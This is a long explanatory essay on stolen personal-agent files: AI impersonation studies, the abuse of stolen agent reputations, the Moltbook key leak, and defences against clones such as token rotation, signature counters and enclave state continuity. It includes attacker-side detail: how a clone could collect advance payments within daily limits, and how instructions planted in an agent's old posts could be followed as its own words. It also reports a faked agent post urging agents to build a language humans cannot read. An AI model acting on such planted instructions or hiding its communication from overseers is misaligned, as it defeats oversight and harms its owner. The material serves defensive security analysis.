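In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI imitations of people could fool those who knew them. They built imitations of 12 people and had 114 participants who knew them chat for three minutes at a time, either with the person or with an imitation. The best imitation used a small Llama model, fine-tuned (further trained) on the person's messages and connected to a searchable memory of the person's life. It passed as the real person in 44.44% of chats. The real people passed in only 70.53%, so participants often mistook someone they knew for an AI.

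Maya's clone would more closely resemble the imitations made without fine-tuning, which used only a sample of chat, a memory and instructions. The best of these, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed in 25.00% of chats, and one built on GPT-4o passed in 5.41%. These imitations tended to be too enthusiastic. But a thief with her sent mail could fine-tune a model without much difficulty, since Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5.

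Adding memory to the fine-tuned model raised the pass rate only from 42.11% to 44.44%, although it made chats about personal subjects more convincing. The model sometimes inserted remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

Participants reliably caught the imitations by asking about current events or where the person was at that moment, but not by asking "Are you AI?" An agent with web access could now look up the news, and a stolen calendar token might reveal Maya's whereabouts until she revokes it. A thief with only the copied memory has no information from after 02:00 on Monday.

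Imitations built from a person's private messages fool strangers more easily than friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's messages to build several imitations. They then asked people to rank the imitations' replies and the volunteer's real reply by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. Seven acquaintances put the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had seen only a basic profile, preferred one of the memory-based imitations to the real reply. The study also found that fine-tuning supplied the volunteer's style, while memory supplied opinions and preferences.

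A newer experiment had friends compare the real person and the imitation in the same chat. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of one of the paper's authors from 434,085 messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography, without fine-tuning. His friends chose the imitation over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the imitation in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, either result could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that the imitation is more convincing than a human impostor or less convincing than the real person.

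Its interviews are more informative. The imitation overused the real author's emojis and repeated his phrases. It didn't push back when someone called him incompetent, which one friend found suspicious. Another friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The imitation saw the same messages but didn't mention the city, and it seldom used the biographical facts it had. An imitation therefore needs both someone's memories and the ability to bring up the right one at the right moment.

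All three studies used models from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available, so the pass rates probably understate what a thief could achieve. The judges were also looking for signs of an impostor, which Maya's editor probably won't be doing as he works through his inbox.

### Predicting what Maya would decide

An imitation may get the style and the facts right and still fail when a client asks for a decision. For example, if the editor offers Maya a rushed job on a book she might find distasteful, the clone has to guess whether she would accept.

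Models are poor at predicting how a particular person will respond, even with a lot of information about that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between the predicted and real responses averaged about 0.20. On the study's accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts such as age, sex and education scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734.

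Two earlier projects had reported much better results, with predictions that matched people's answers 85% and 88% as consistently as people repeated their own. Peng and colleagues note that the 88% project didn't compare its predictions with ones from demographics alone. That comparison matters because many people give similar answers, so a model can be right quite often without knowing anything about the individual.

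Interviewing a person for an hour doesn't enable a model to predict their choices. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a model interview 46 adults and then predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. No part of the interviews gave reliably better predictions than the majority answer or a model with no information about the person. The transcripts helped a model identify people's personality types, but knowing those types didn't help predict their choices.

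Past decisions are a better guide when the same question comes up again. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,057 people answered 49 questions twice. The analysis looked at the stable, question-specific ways in which individuals differed from the average answer to each question. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that signal. GPT-4.1-mini, which had other information about the person but not that answer, recovered 10%.

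This makes an agent's memory more useful to a thief than a personality profile. If MEMORY.md records that Maya refuses rushed jobs from this editor, the clone can repeat her last decision without inferring anything about her character. These were survey questions, though, and a freelancer's business choices may be easier or harder to predict.

### How far memory alone would get a thief

No study described here gave an imitator an agent's real memory files and tested the imitation on the owner's own contacts, so any answer about Maya's clients has to come from combining these results.

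While the tokens work, the thief hardly needs to imitate Maya well. If a short request for payment comes from her account in an existing thread, the editor has little reason to examine its style. After she revokes the tokens, the thief has to write from a new address and rely on the memory alone. The memory would probably be enough to fool a client who deals with Maya only occasionally and by email, if the request is routine and the details are right. That client is closer to the strangers in Guo's experiment than to the acquaintances, and the clone can answer questions about old jobs from its notes.

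The same clone would have more trouble with a client who writes to Maya every week, or who mentions something they discussed on Tuesday. It would have to guess at any new kind of decision. With memory alone, it also can't get into a service that requires a login unless the notes contain a working password. If the editor calls Maya on the number he already has before changing her bank details, he will reach the real Maya.

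## Cloned agents that trade on a stolen reputation

Maya's editor can call her before he pays. A stranger who finds her on the translation marketplace sees only 300 completed jobs and an average rating of 4.9. On that basis, he may send a deposit to whoever controls the account.

Strangers use a reputation to judge what to expect, because someone who has done good work 300 times will probably do it again. A reputation also gives its holder something to lose. If Maya cheated a client, she would get a bad review and lose future jobs, so clients have some reason to trust her even if they suspect she would like to cheat. A clone with a working token for the account gets the full benefit of the ratings, but the thief has no reason to protect them because he didn't earn them and expects to lose access sooner or later.

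Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that brings in future business. The value of the work that clients entrust to an agent, *v*, rises with its average score and with the amount of evidence behind the score, so 4.9 from 300 jobs attracts more work than 4.9 from three. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee, or takes what it can and carries on with a damaged or new identity. The immediate payoff from cheating is

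```
payoff = (theta - k_S) * v - k_R
```

where *theta* is the share of *v* that a cheat can take, *k_S* is the share he forfeits from a deposit, and *k_R* is the cost of getting back into business. A good reputation therefore has two opposite effects. It makes honesty worth more in the long run, but it also raises *v*, the amount there is to steal.

### What 300 good ratings are worth to a thief

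Suppose the marketplace lets a translator with Maya's record ask for half the price in advance, and on Monday the clone accepts 12 jobs at $500 each. Then *v* is $6,000 and *theta* is 0.5. Suppose also that the marketplace holds a deposit from Maya worth 30% of her current jobs, and starting again would cost her $1,000. If Maya cheated these clients herself, she would make (0.5 − 0.3) × $6,000 − $1,000 = $200 and lose years of income from the account. The thief makes the full $3,000 in advance payments, because Maya forfeits the deposit and pays to start again.

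The clients' advance payments arrive in Maya's payment account, where her daily limit of $1,000 applies. If the original agent spends nothing, the clone can send the thief $1,000 on Monday, $1,000 on Tuesday and $1,000 just after midnight on Wednesday. All the money is gone about nine hours before Maya finds out.

If the clone promises to deliver on Friday, no client has a reason to complain before then, so the ratings give no warning. Maya's original agent is more likely to expose the fraud, because it uses the same account and may see 12 jobs it never accepted. It might report them to her, or it might just start translating them.

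A patient thief could have a rented model do the translations and collect the income for as long as the tokens last. This would attract fewer complaints, but he could lose access any day, so he has a strong incentive to take the advance payments and leave.

Even after the complaints arrive, Maya's average rating changes slowly. If all 12 clients leave one star, it falls from 4.9 to 4.75, which might still reassure a 13th client. Returning to 4.9 would then take 468 five-star reviews in a row, more than all the reviews she has received so far. Cairn, a rating system for agents described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), gives older ratings less weight. On a marketplace that did the same, Maya's rating would both fall and recover faster.

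The clients lose the $3,000 first. If the marketplace refunds them, it bears the loss itself or recovers some of it from Maya's deposit. Maya loses her rating in either case, unless the marketplace agrees to remove the reviews.

Escrow would prevent much of this. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, in which the client pays into escrow and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. The clone would then be paid only if its translation satisfied the evaluator.

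### Cheap new names make old ones valuable

The thief could also open his own marketplace account, but it would start with no ratings. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why such an account is worth much less.

In the model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can drop a name and return under a new one without losing points.

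If players had to keep their names, they could punish anyone who cheated, and nearly everyone would cooperate. With free names, a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer. The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. Cheating a cooperative partner gains one point, so returning as a newcomer has to cost at least one point on average. In a large population that makes few mistakes, this requires established players to cheat newcomers in the following share of their meetings:

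```
q = 1 / ((1 - α) * (2 - α))
```

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, *q* is about 58% and the average payoff is 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95 points per round instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better, so some distrust of honest newcomers is unavoidable when names are free.

Friedman and Resnick don't model theft, but the same numbers show what a stolen name would be worth. When a cheat with a new name meets an established player, he gets 2 points only if that player cooperates. That happens about 42% of the time, so he averages 0.83 points. With a stolen, established name, he gets 2 points in his first round, before his cheating appears on the record. A thief therefore gains more from an established name in markets where newcomers are trusted less.

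Friedman and Resnick's remedies make it harder to escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. One is an entry fee, though it also keeps out some honest people who can't afford it. Another is a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier", a pseudonym backed by a private key, which an intermediary issues only once to each person in a given community. Neither remedy stops someone from using a stolen name. A thief who copied the key to Maya's once-in-a-lifetime identifier could sign as her, and the intermediary's rule would stop her from getting another. If the intermediary made an exception for theft, cheats could get new identifiers by claiming to be victims. Friedman and Resnick see the same difficulty with honest mistakes, which players have to punish because cheats would otherwise claim to have made one.

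### The Moltbook exposure

In early 2026, a leak exposed the keys to about 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network where AI agents post, comment and vote. The leak also put at risk the reputation attached to each account, including the karma score an agent earns from its posts. Moltbook had launched in late January, and its founder, Matt Schlicht, said an AI had written all the code.

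*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the code Moltbook's website sent to every visitor's browser included a key to its database. Such a key is safe to publish if the database restricts which rows each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not set up these restrictions. Anyone with the key could read and change the whole database, which included 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of the conversations, agents had shared working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys.

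Each agent's record held its API key, claim token and karma. The API key let its holder post as the agent, and the claim token let a person register as the agent's owner. Wiz published the record of an agent called KingMolt, with the secrets shortened, which showed 502,223 karma and 18 followers. A thief could have sorted the records by karma and started with the highest-scoring accounts.

The karma itself may not have meant much. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register more. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz could register a million agents in minutes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found posts or comments from only 184,909 agents in the data it collected, so many of the exposed keys probably belonged to unused accounts.

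Moltbook closed the database in stages, with help from Wiz:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the agents' keys and owners' email addresses |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables for agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
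| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still edit any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with about 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The repair took just under three hours from Wiz's report. It didn't cancel any keys that someone had already copied, and Moltbook later reset them all.

In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, the hacker Jameson O'Reilly, who had found the flaw independently, explained that the leak meant an attacker could fully impersonate any agent on the platform. Only about 16,000 accounts had a verified owner, and the claim tokens would have let an attacker take over any of the other 1.47 million before its owner finished setup. An attacker could also have written instructions into an agent's old posts, which the agent might later read as its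 own words and follow.

The known incidents were much more limited. Wiz edited a live post as a test. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, the news site 404 Media checked the exposed database and demonstrated a takeover with O'Reilly's permission.

There is one reported case of real misuse. In a widely shared post, an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language that humans couldn't read. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers, whom it doesn't name, confirmed that a person had used the database flaw to post it under an agent's credentials.

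Other accounts suggest that people were behind such posts, but not that they used stolen keys. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* says that several posts about private communication between agents appear to have promoted commercial services. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined six viral phenomena on the site and found signs of human involvement in four: either the first agents to post had irregular timing, or the topic declined sharply after the site restarted. But Wiz showed that a person could post as an agent with a simple web request, without stealing anyone's key. The stolen-credentials case is therefore plausible but thinly documented, and none of these reports describes anyone using stolen karma to get money.

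Moltbook's leak also differed from the theft of Maya's files because it exposed keys held by a platform but not the agents' memories or persona files. An impostor would therefore have had an agent's name and score but little idea of how it usually behaved.

### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for language model agents, whether or not anyone steals them. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because one name may cover several quite different actors. Their argument runs as follows:

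1. Reputation is a feedback loop. People observe what someone does, decide how far to trust him and punish bad conduct, and the prospect of punishment affects what he does next.
2. The loop needs eight conditions. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently and meet the same parties repeatedly. Both it and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe its conduct. Punishment must hurt, new identities must be costly, and onlookers must learn from the punishment of others.
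3. Language model agents don't meet these conditions. An operator can replace any part of an agent, and a new prompt can give it a different character. Its memory sits outside the model, where others can wipe or edit it, and anyone can copy the agent at almost no cost.
4. Punishing the person behind the agent works only while someone identifiable is in control.
5. Reputation therefore can't support trust in agents. Operators and platforms should limit and monitor what agents do instead of rating them afterwards.

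The first premise seems too narrow, because a rating can be useful even when the thing rated can't fear a bad one. Kettle reviews, for example, help buyers. Hu and colleagues reply that a manufactured product stays the same and its maker is liable for defects, while an agent's parts can change without notice. This is a good answer for an agent whose operator keeps changing its model and prompt, but a weaker one for an agent that has used much the same setup for 300 jobs.

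An agent's parts can change, as the third premise says, but less follows from the agent's detachable memory than the premise implies. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn from punishment in a lasting way, because the model's weights stay fixed and external memory is more like someone else's database than the agent's own past. But for a client, it hardly matters where the lesson is stored. If Maya gets a bad review for a late delivery, she can add a rule about deadlines to AGENTS.md, and the next client benefits as long as the agent follows it.

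The ease of copying is a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit the fact that an agent can be copied or have its parts changed. An operator can keep a trusted name while replacing the agent behind it, or drop a name with a bad reputation and start a fresh agent. An attacker can also copy a trusted agent's abilities and run the copy under a new name, which they call "fork laundering". Unlike the clone of Maya's agent, that copy doesn't inherit the original's ratings.

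### Attaching reputation to an owner, a deposit or a key

Perhaps an agent's owner can be held accountable for its record if the agent can't. Maya owns the marketplace account, depends on the income and can change how her agent behaves, so bad reviews affect her even if they mean nothing to the agent. Hu and colleagues accept that this works when an operator is identifiable, and they make a similar point about companies, whose reputations matter because shareholders, executives and employees can suffer. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents and some end up with no human in charge. That may happen, but their conclusion is too broad for an agent like Maya's, which has one identifiable owner.

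State theft also weakens the owner's accountability because the bad reviews punish Maya, who doesn't control the clone. They give her a reason to protect her files and report a theft quickly, but they don't deter the thief. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity tie together its operator, service address, software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A check of the service address might expose a clone on another server if clients connected to Maya's agent directly, but on the marketplace they see only her account.

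A deposit has the same weakness, since the thief loses nothing when the marketplace takes Maya's money. It can still compensate the clients, and would cover $1,800 of their $3,000 in the example above. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits make honest work more expensive, because the money is tied up. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but say that this replaces reputation with economic regulation.

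A key is more useful against a clone, provided the thief can't copy it. If Maya's private key is in a security chip and the marketplace requires a fresh signature for each new job, a clone on the thief's machine can't accept jobs. A key stored in a file doesn't give this protection, because a thief who copies the file can also produce valid signatures, and the marketplace can't tell from a signature which copy of the key made it.

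Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new check and resets its reputation. This would catch a clone whose instructions the thief had edited, but an exact copy would pass. Maya's own agent would also trigger the check whenever it saved a note to memory, unless the system ignored such changes. Their other proposal, monitoring behaviour as it happens, suits her case better. The marketplace could notice 12 new jobs in one day followed by immediate withdrawals, and hold the money until it had contacted Maya.

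### Registries that carry reputation from place to place

Maya's ratings exist only on one marketplace, whose staff can freeze the account or delete false reviews. Some developers want agents to have a public reputation that no company controls. The best-known attempt is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for recording agents on a blockchain. Each agent gets a number and a transferable token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent. The token links to a public file that lists where clients can reach the agent. A separate registry stores ratings under the agent's number.

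Because the ratings belong to the number, they stay with the agent when its token changes hands. If Maya registered her agent this way, the effect of a theft would depend on which key the thief got:

| Event | What the new holder can do | Who benefits from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the owner key but leaves the token in place | Direct clients to his own server and payments to his own wallet | The thief, until Maya changes the entry back or moves the token |
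| A thief uses the owner key to move the token to his own address | Everything an owner can do, while Maya loses control | The thief |
| A thief copies only the key to the agent's working wallet | Sign payments from that wallet | Maya, who still owns the token |
| Maya sells the token | Everything an owner can do | The buyer |

The second case is worse than the theft of Maya's marketplace token because the thief can take the identity away from her. Alchemy, a blockchain tools company, recommends using different keys for the owner and the agent's wallet. If Maya kept the owner key off the computer in her study, Monday's malware could not have copied it.

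The standard has a partial safeguard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transfer clears the agent's payment address, and that the new wallet must sign before another address can be set. The thief can provide this signature because he controls the new wallet. The registry doesn't reset the agent's ratings after a transfer. However, the blockchain records the transfer publicly, so a careful client could see that the agent had a new owner and give less weight to its older ratings.

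A rule against transfers would also have a drawback. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that people who can sell a good name when they leave have a reason to protect it until then.

At present, few of these reputations are worth stealing. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey with figures updated to 1 September 2026, counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. Xiong and colleagues studied the three busiest up to 13 May and found that most entries were placeholders:

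| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and at least one live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as part of coordinated fake groups | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings once those reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

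A thief has little reason to steal a rating he can fake for less than six cents. If registries make ratings expensive to fake, genuine ratings will become more useful to clients and more attractive to thieves.

Maya would also find it harder to repair her record because the registry is permanent. A client can revoke a rating, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a response, so she could add an explanation to each of the clone's 12 bad reviews, but only the clients who wrote the reviews could withdraw them.

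## Why stolen files cannot show which copy is the original

Suppose that at 02:05 on Monday, five minutes after the theft, the marketplace suspects that two agents are using Maya's account. Its staff can't see either agent's computer, so they can only question both agents and compare the answers. No question about Maya, her clients or her agent's past work will help them identify the original.

### The argument

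The marketplace is a counterparty, which here means any person, service or other agent that deals with Maya's agent. The argument has four steps:

1. A counterparty receives only messages.
2. Each message depends on the agent's state, on public information, on what the counterparty asked, and on chance, because a model can answer the same question in different ways.
3. At the moment of the theft, both copies have the same state. The thief can also rent the same model and install the same harness.
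4. Both copies therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities, and no question that they answer from that state can separate them.

In symbols, each answer has the form

```
answer = f(S, P, q, r)
```

where *S* is the agent state, *P* is public information, *q* is the question and *r* is chance. The theft makes *S* equal for both copies, and the other three were never secret or never differed. A test that accepts the original 99% of the time will therefore accept the clone 99% of the time. If the staff thought beforehand that either agent was equally likely to be the original, they should still think so afterwards. Asking a hundred questions doesn't help, because each follow-up starts from the same state and the same conversation. Asking for a signature doesn't help either if the private key was in the stolen files.

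Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make the same point about agents in general. In *AI Identity*, they reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that anyone can replicate an agent's software image, model or API key "with no cryptographic distinction between the copies". They argue that without a link to particular hardware, nobody can enforce a limit of one running instance. They also reject behaviour as a sign of identity, since the same prompt can lead to quite different actions. If the marketplace's staff got one odd answer, they couldn't tell whether it came from a clone or from the model's normal variation.

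More elaborate identity checks have the same problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent's model, its behaviour over time, its cryptographic key and a signed delegation from its human owner. These checks could catch an operator who swaps in a different model under a trusted name, but an exact clone has the right model and behaviour, and it carries Maya's delegation. If the key was in the stolen files, the clone can also sign. The design omits trusted hardware so that it can work on most machines.

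Counterparties see connection data as well as messages, but this data cannot reliably show which copy is the original. Maya's mail service records the network address and time of each request. A login from another country is a useful warning, but Maya might be travelling or might have moved her agent to a rented server. The thief can also avoid the warning by routing his traffic through her infected computer.

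It also wouldn't help the staff to ask about something the thief didn't copy, such as the newest file in Maya's Downloads folder. Only the original could look up the answer, but the clone could make one up. The staff have never seen that folder, so they couldn't tell which file name was right.

The argument is only about evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy can be the same agent as the original, but whoever is right, the staff still cannot tell from the files which copy is the original.

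### How the copies drift apart

The copies start to differ as soon as they receive different messages. Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, describe this with a simple model of a program that someone has cloned. Each new state is a function *F* of the previous state and the latest input. If the original receives inputs *I₁* and *I₂* while the clone receives *I₃*, their states are

```
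original:  S1 = F(S0, I1)    S2 = F(S1, I2)
clone:     S3' = F(S0, I3)
```

The original and the clone both start from *S₀*, the state at 02:00 on Monday. By Tuesday evening, the original's memory covers two days of Maya's work, while the clone's covers the 12 jobs it accepted for the thief.

Differences between the two agents' memories after the theft don't show which copy is the original. A stranger who asks both agents what they did on Tuesday will get two accounts, both consistent with everything that happened before the theft. Either account could also be false, because whoever controls an agent's files can write any history into them, with any dates. A diary in the agent's memory therefore isn't evidence of who wrote it.

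A counterparty can tell the copies apart more reliably with a record of his own. Suppose Maya connects her agent to a publisher's project website on Monday afternoon, after the theft, so the clone doesn't have the login. On Tuesday, the original and her editor agree on a new deadline there. If an agent emails the editor on Wednesday, he can ask which date they agreed on and check the answer against the website.

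| Counterparty | His own record since the theft | What he can tell on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| A new client | None | Nothing |
| A client whose last job was a year ago | None, and both copies remember the old job | Nothing |
| The editor | The deadline he agreed with the original | The original knows the date and the clone has to guess |
| A client who hired the clone on Monday | The clone's promises | The clone knows what it promised, so **the original looks like the impostor** |

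A private record therefore shows only whether someone is dealing with the same agent as last time. This helps Maya if the earlier agent was hers. The record also has to cover something the clone couldn't read, and while the clone has the mailbox token, it can look up anything the original agreed to by email.

### Two copies of one refresh token

Online services already have to deal with two parties holding the same secret. *RFC 9700*, the current OAuth security guidance from the internet standards body IETF, describes how refresh token rotation can expose a theft. The login server cancels the old token at each renewal but keeps a record of how it relates to the new one. If the old token is used again, two parties must have had it.

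Maya's services leave old refresh tokens valid, which is how the clone keeps its access until Wednesday. If her mail service rotated them instead, Monday would go like this:

| Time | Event | Refresh token that still works |
|---|---|---|
| 01:40 | The original renews and receives an access token, valid until 02:40, and refresh token R1 | R1 |
| 02:00 | The malware copies both tokens | R1 |
| 02:15 | The clone presents R1 and receives a new access token and R2 | R2 |
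| 02:40 | The original presents R1. The server recognises it as used and revokes R2 | **None** |
| 03:15 | The clone's access token expires and the clone can't renew it | **None** |

The server can't determine from the used token whether the thief sent it. In this case the original did, but if the original had renewed first, the clone would have presented R1 second and the server would have received exactly the same thing. The server therefore cancels the active token and shuts out both copies.

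This reduces the thief's access to the mailbox from as much as 30 days to 75 minutes. The clone keeps the last 35 of those minutes only if the service accepts access tokens until they expire, without checking whether the login behind them has been revoked. In the morning, Maya has to sign in again with her password. The thief can't do that unless the agent's notes contain the password. The service can therefore use the password to tell Maya from the thief, while the token only shows that there is a problem.

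Rotation detects nothing if only one copy renews. Suppose Maya's computer loses power at 02:05 and she is away for three weeks. The clone can renew every hour, about 500 times, and each time it presents a token that has not been used before. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, but the clone's renewals count as activity. The server will detect the theft only when Maya turns her computer on and the original presents R1. A thief needn't wait for a power cut, since malware that can copy the files can probably also stop the original agent.

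The server can also raise false alarms. If Maya restored her agent from last week's backup, the agent would present an old refresh token and the server would cancel the current one. A restored original and a clone both start from an earlier state, so the server can't tell them apart.

RFC 9700 allows servers to bind the refresh token to a private key instead. It requires one method or the other for programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as most software installed on a user's computer. Binding would help Maya only if the key wasn't in the stolen files.

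### Signature counters

Passkeys and security keys have a similar clone detector. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind them, recommends that the device holding a private key keep a counter. The device raises the counter at each sign-in and includes the new value in the signed message. The website stores the latest value and checks that the next one is higher.

If a thief copied a key when the counter stood at 100, the clone's first signature would carry 101. When the original next signed in, it would also send 101, and the website would detect that the number hadn't risen. As with the refresh token, the repeated number doesn't show whether the original or the clone sent it. W3C adds that a faulty device or two messages arriving in the wrong order may also cause the repeat.

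A thief who controls the clone's software can also choose the number. If he sends 5,000, the website will accept it and then flag the original's next 4,899 signatures. A website that simply rejects low numbers would therefore block the original instead of the thief.

ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023), an article on a security blog, argues that a counter is useful only if the website locks the account and investigates after a mismatch. If the website only rejects the attempt, an attacker can raise the number and try again, while an ordinary user assumes there was a glitch and also tries again. Every website the author had seen check the counter treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and the author had never heard of a counter catching an attack.

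Many credentials now have no counter. Passkeys that synchronise between a person's phone and laptop leave it out, because its value would have to be kept the same on every device. The standard lets such credentials report zero every time. Miller (2026), who maintains two software libraries for the standard, suggested in January 2026 that its working group discuss whether checking the counter was still worthwhile. His own libraries check it because the standard calls for it.

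A counter may be more practical for an agent that signs in hundreds of times a day from one computer, since the clone's and the original's counts would soon conflict. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a counter for agents whose keys sit in secure hardware. Revocation would be automatic when the number fails to rise, but nobody has fully built the system.

### Old snapshots and cloned enclaves

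Researchers in trusted computing were studying this problem before personal agents existed. They try to protect a program even from the operating system it runs on. The program has to store its data on an ordinary disk, so an attacker who controls the disk can keep an old copy of the data and put it back later.

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "state continuity" to mean that a program should resume after any interruption in the state it was in before. Encryption and signatures don't guarantee this, because an old snapshot is still genuine. A program restored from one runs without any of the changes made since, so an attacker could use an old snapshot to undo a password change, for instance.

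One fix is to number each snapshot and keep the latest number in a security chip. But if the computer crashes after the chip moves to the next number and before the new snapshot reaches the disk, no snapshot will ever match again and the program can't restart. Also, some chips of the time could increase a counter only once every five seconds, and their protected memory would fail within 28 hours if a program wrote to it every second.

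Memoir instead keeps a short summary of every request the program has received in protected memory. After a crash, the program may repeat its last request but may not accept a different one from the same snapshot. This added 76 milliseconds to each request. Parno and colleagues also produced a computer-checked proof of the design's safety.

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that such systems treat every return to an earlier state as an attack, even one the owner wants after data corruption or a bad configuration.

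Restoring an old snapshot and running two copies at once are different attacks, and a defence against one may not stop the other. Briongos and Soriente studied this in Intel SGX, a processor feature that runs programs in protected areas called enclaves. SGX encrypts an enclave's stored data with a key that depends on the processor, so nobody can open the data on another machine. That is far more protection than Maya's text files have. But the operating system can start any number of enclaves running the same program on one machine, all with the same identity and access to the same stored data. Intel acknowledges that SGX can't distinguish between them.

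To exploit this, an attacker runs two enclaves from the same state and sends some customers to each. He might then spend the same coins twice in a payment program, or get around a password manager's limit on wrong guesses. Both enclaves have to run between two updates of the stored state. If the second starts after the first has saved, it loads the latest state and no split occurs.

Briongos and Soriente examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning. Three of these already used counters that stopped old snapshots. One was BI-SGX, a data-analysis program that earlier researchers had proposed to repair with a counter, but the team successfully attacked the repaired version by cloning it. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) report in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that 64.3% of the encrypted databases and data stores in the sample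 were vulnerable. An attacker could show two customers different versions of the same database.

An enclave can sometimes detect a clone on its own machine. Briongos and Soriente's defence, CloneBuster, makes each enclave repeatedly fill a chosen part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Two enclaves running the same program use the same part and keep pushing out each other's data, which causes delays that reveal the clone. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and slowed programs by at most 4%. It couldn't find the clone of Maya's agent, because that clone runs on a different computer with a different cache.

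Full protection requires outside help. In *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), a group of machines keep track of one another's state, so an attacker has to reset all of them to use an old snapshot or a second copy without being detected. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a system in which the customers jointly keep the record. Of the 72 applications in the SGX study, 11 relied on an outside party, and nine of those used a blockchain or similar shared ledger.

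Briongos and Soriente consider trusted outside parties hard to find in practice. Maya already has candidates, because her mail, payment and marketplace services receive requests from both copies and could compare them, as the login server does with refresh tokens. However, enclave defences depend on the attacker running the protected program unaltered, whereas Maya's thief can change anything in the harness on his own machine, including any check for clones.

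### Regaining security after a complete theft

*On Post-compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016), a paper on secure messaging, showed that under some conditions two people can communicate securely again after an attacker has copied all of one person's secrets.

Recovery is easier if the attacker could use a key for a while but couldn't copy it, for example because it was stored in a security chip. Fairly standard protocols are secure again once he loses access to the chip. If he copied the key, no protocol that starts afresh each time can shut him out, because he can do everything the real owner can. The marketplace's questions fail for much the same reason.

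Protocols that carry information over from one conversation to the next can lock out a stolen copy. Suppose that Maya's agent and the marketplace created a new random secret every time they connected, and that each connection required the secret from the one before. After the theft, the original connects first and agrees on a new secret with the marketplace without the thief interfering. The thief's copy can then no longer connect, because the new secret was created after he took Monday's files.

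The protocol restores security for whichever copy connects first. If that is the clone, it gets the new secret and the original is left with the old one. Maya's agent might not contact the marketplace until its next scheduled task, while a thief with an automated script could do so within seconds. He can also leave malware on her computer to copy each new secret as it arrives. Recovery therefore requires an exchange that he neither controls nor observes, and Maya can't be sure of having one until she has removed any malware.

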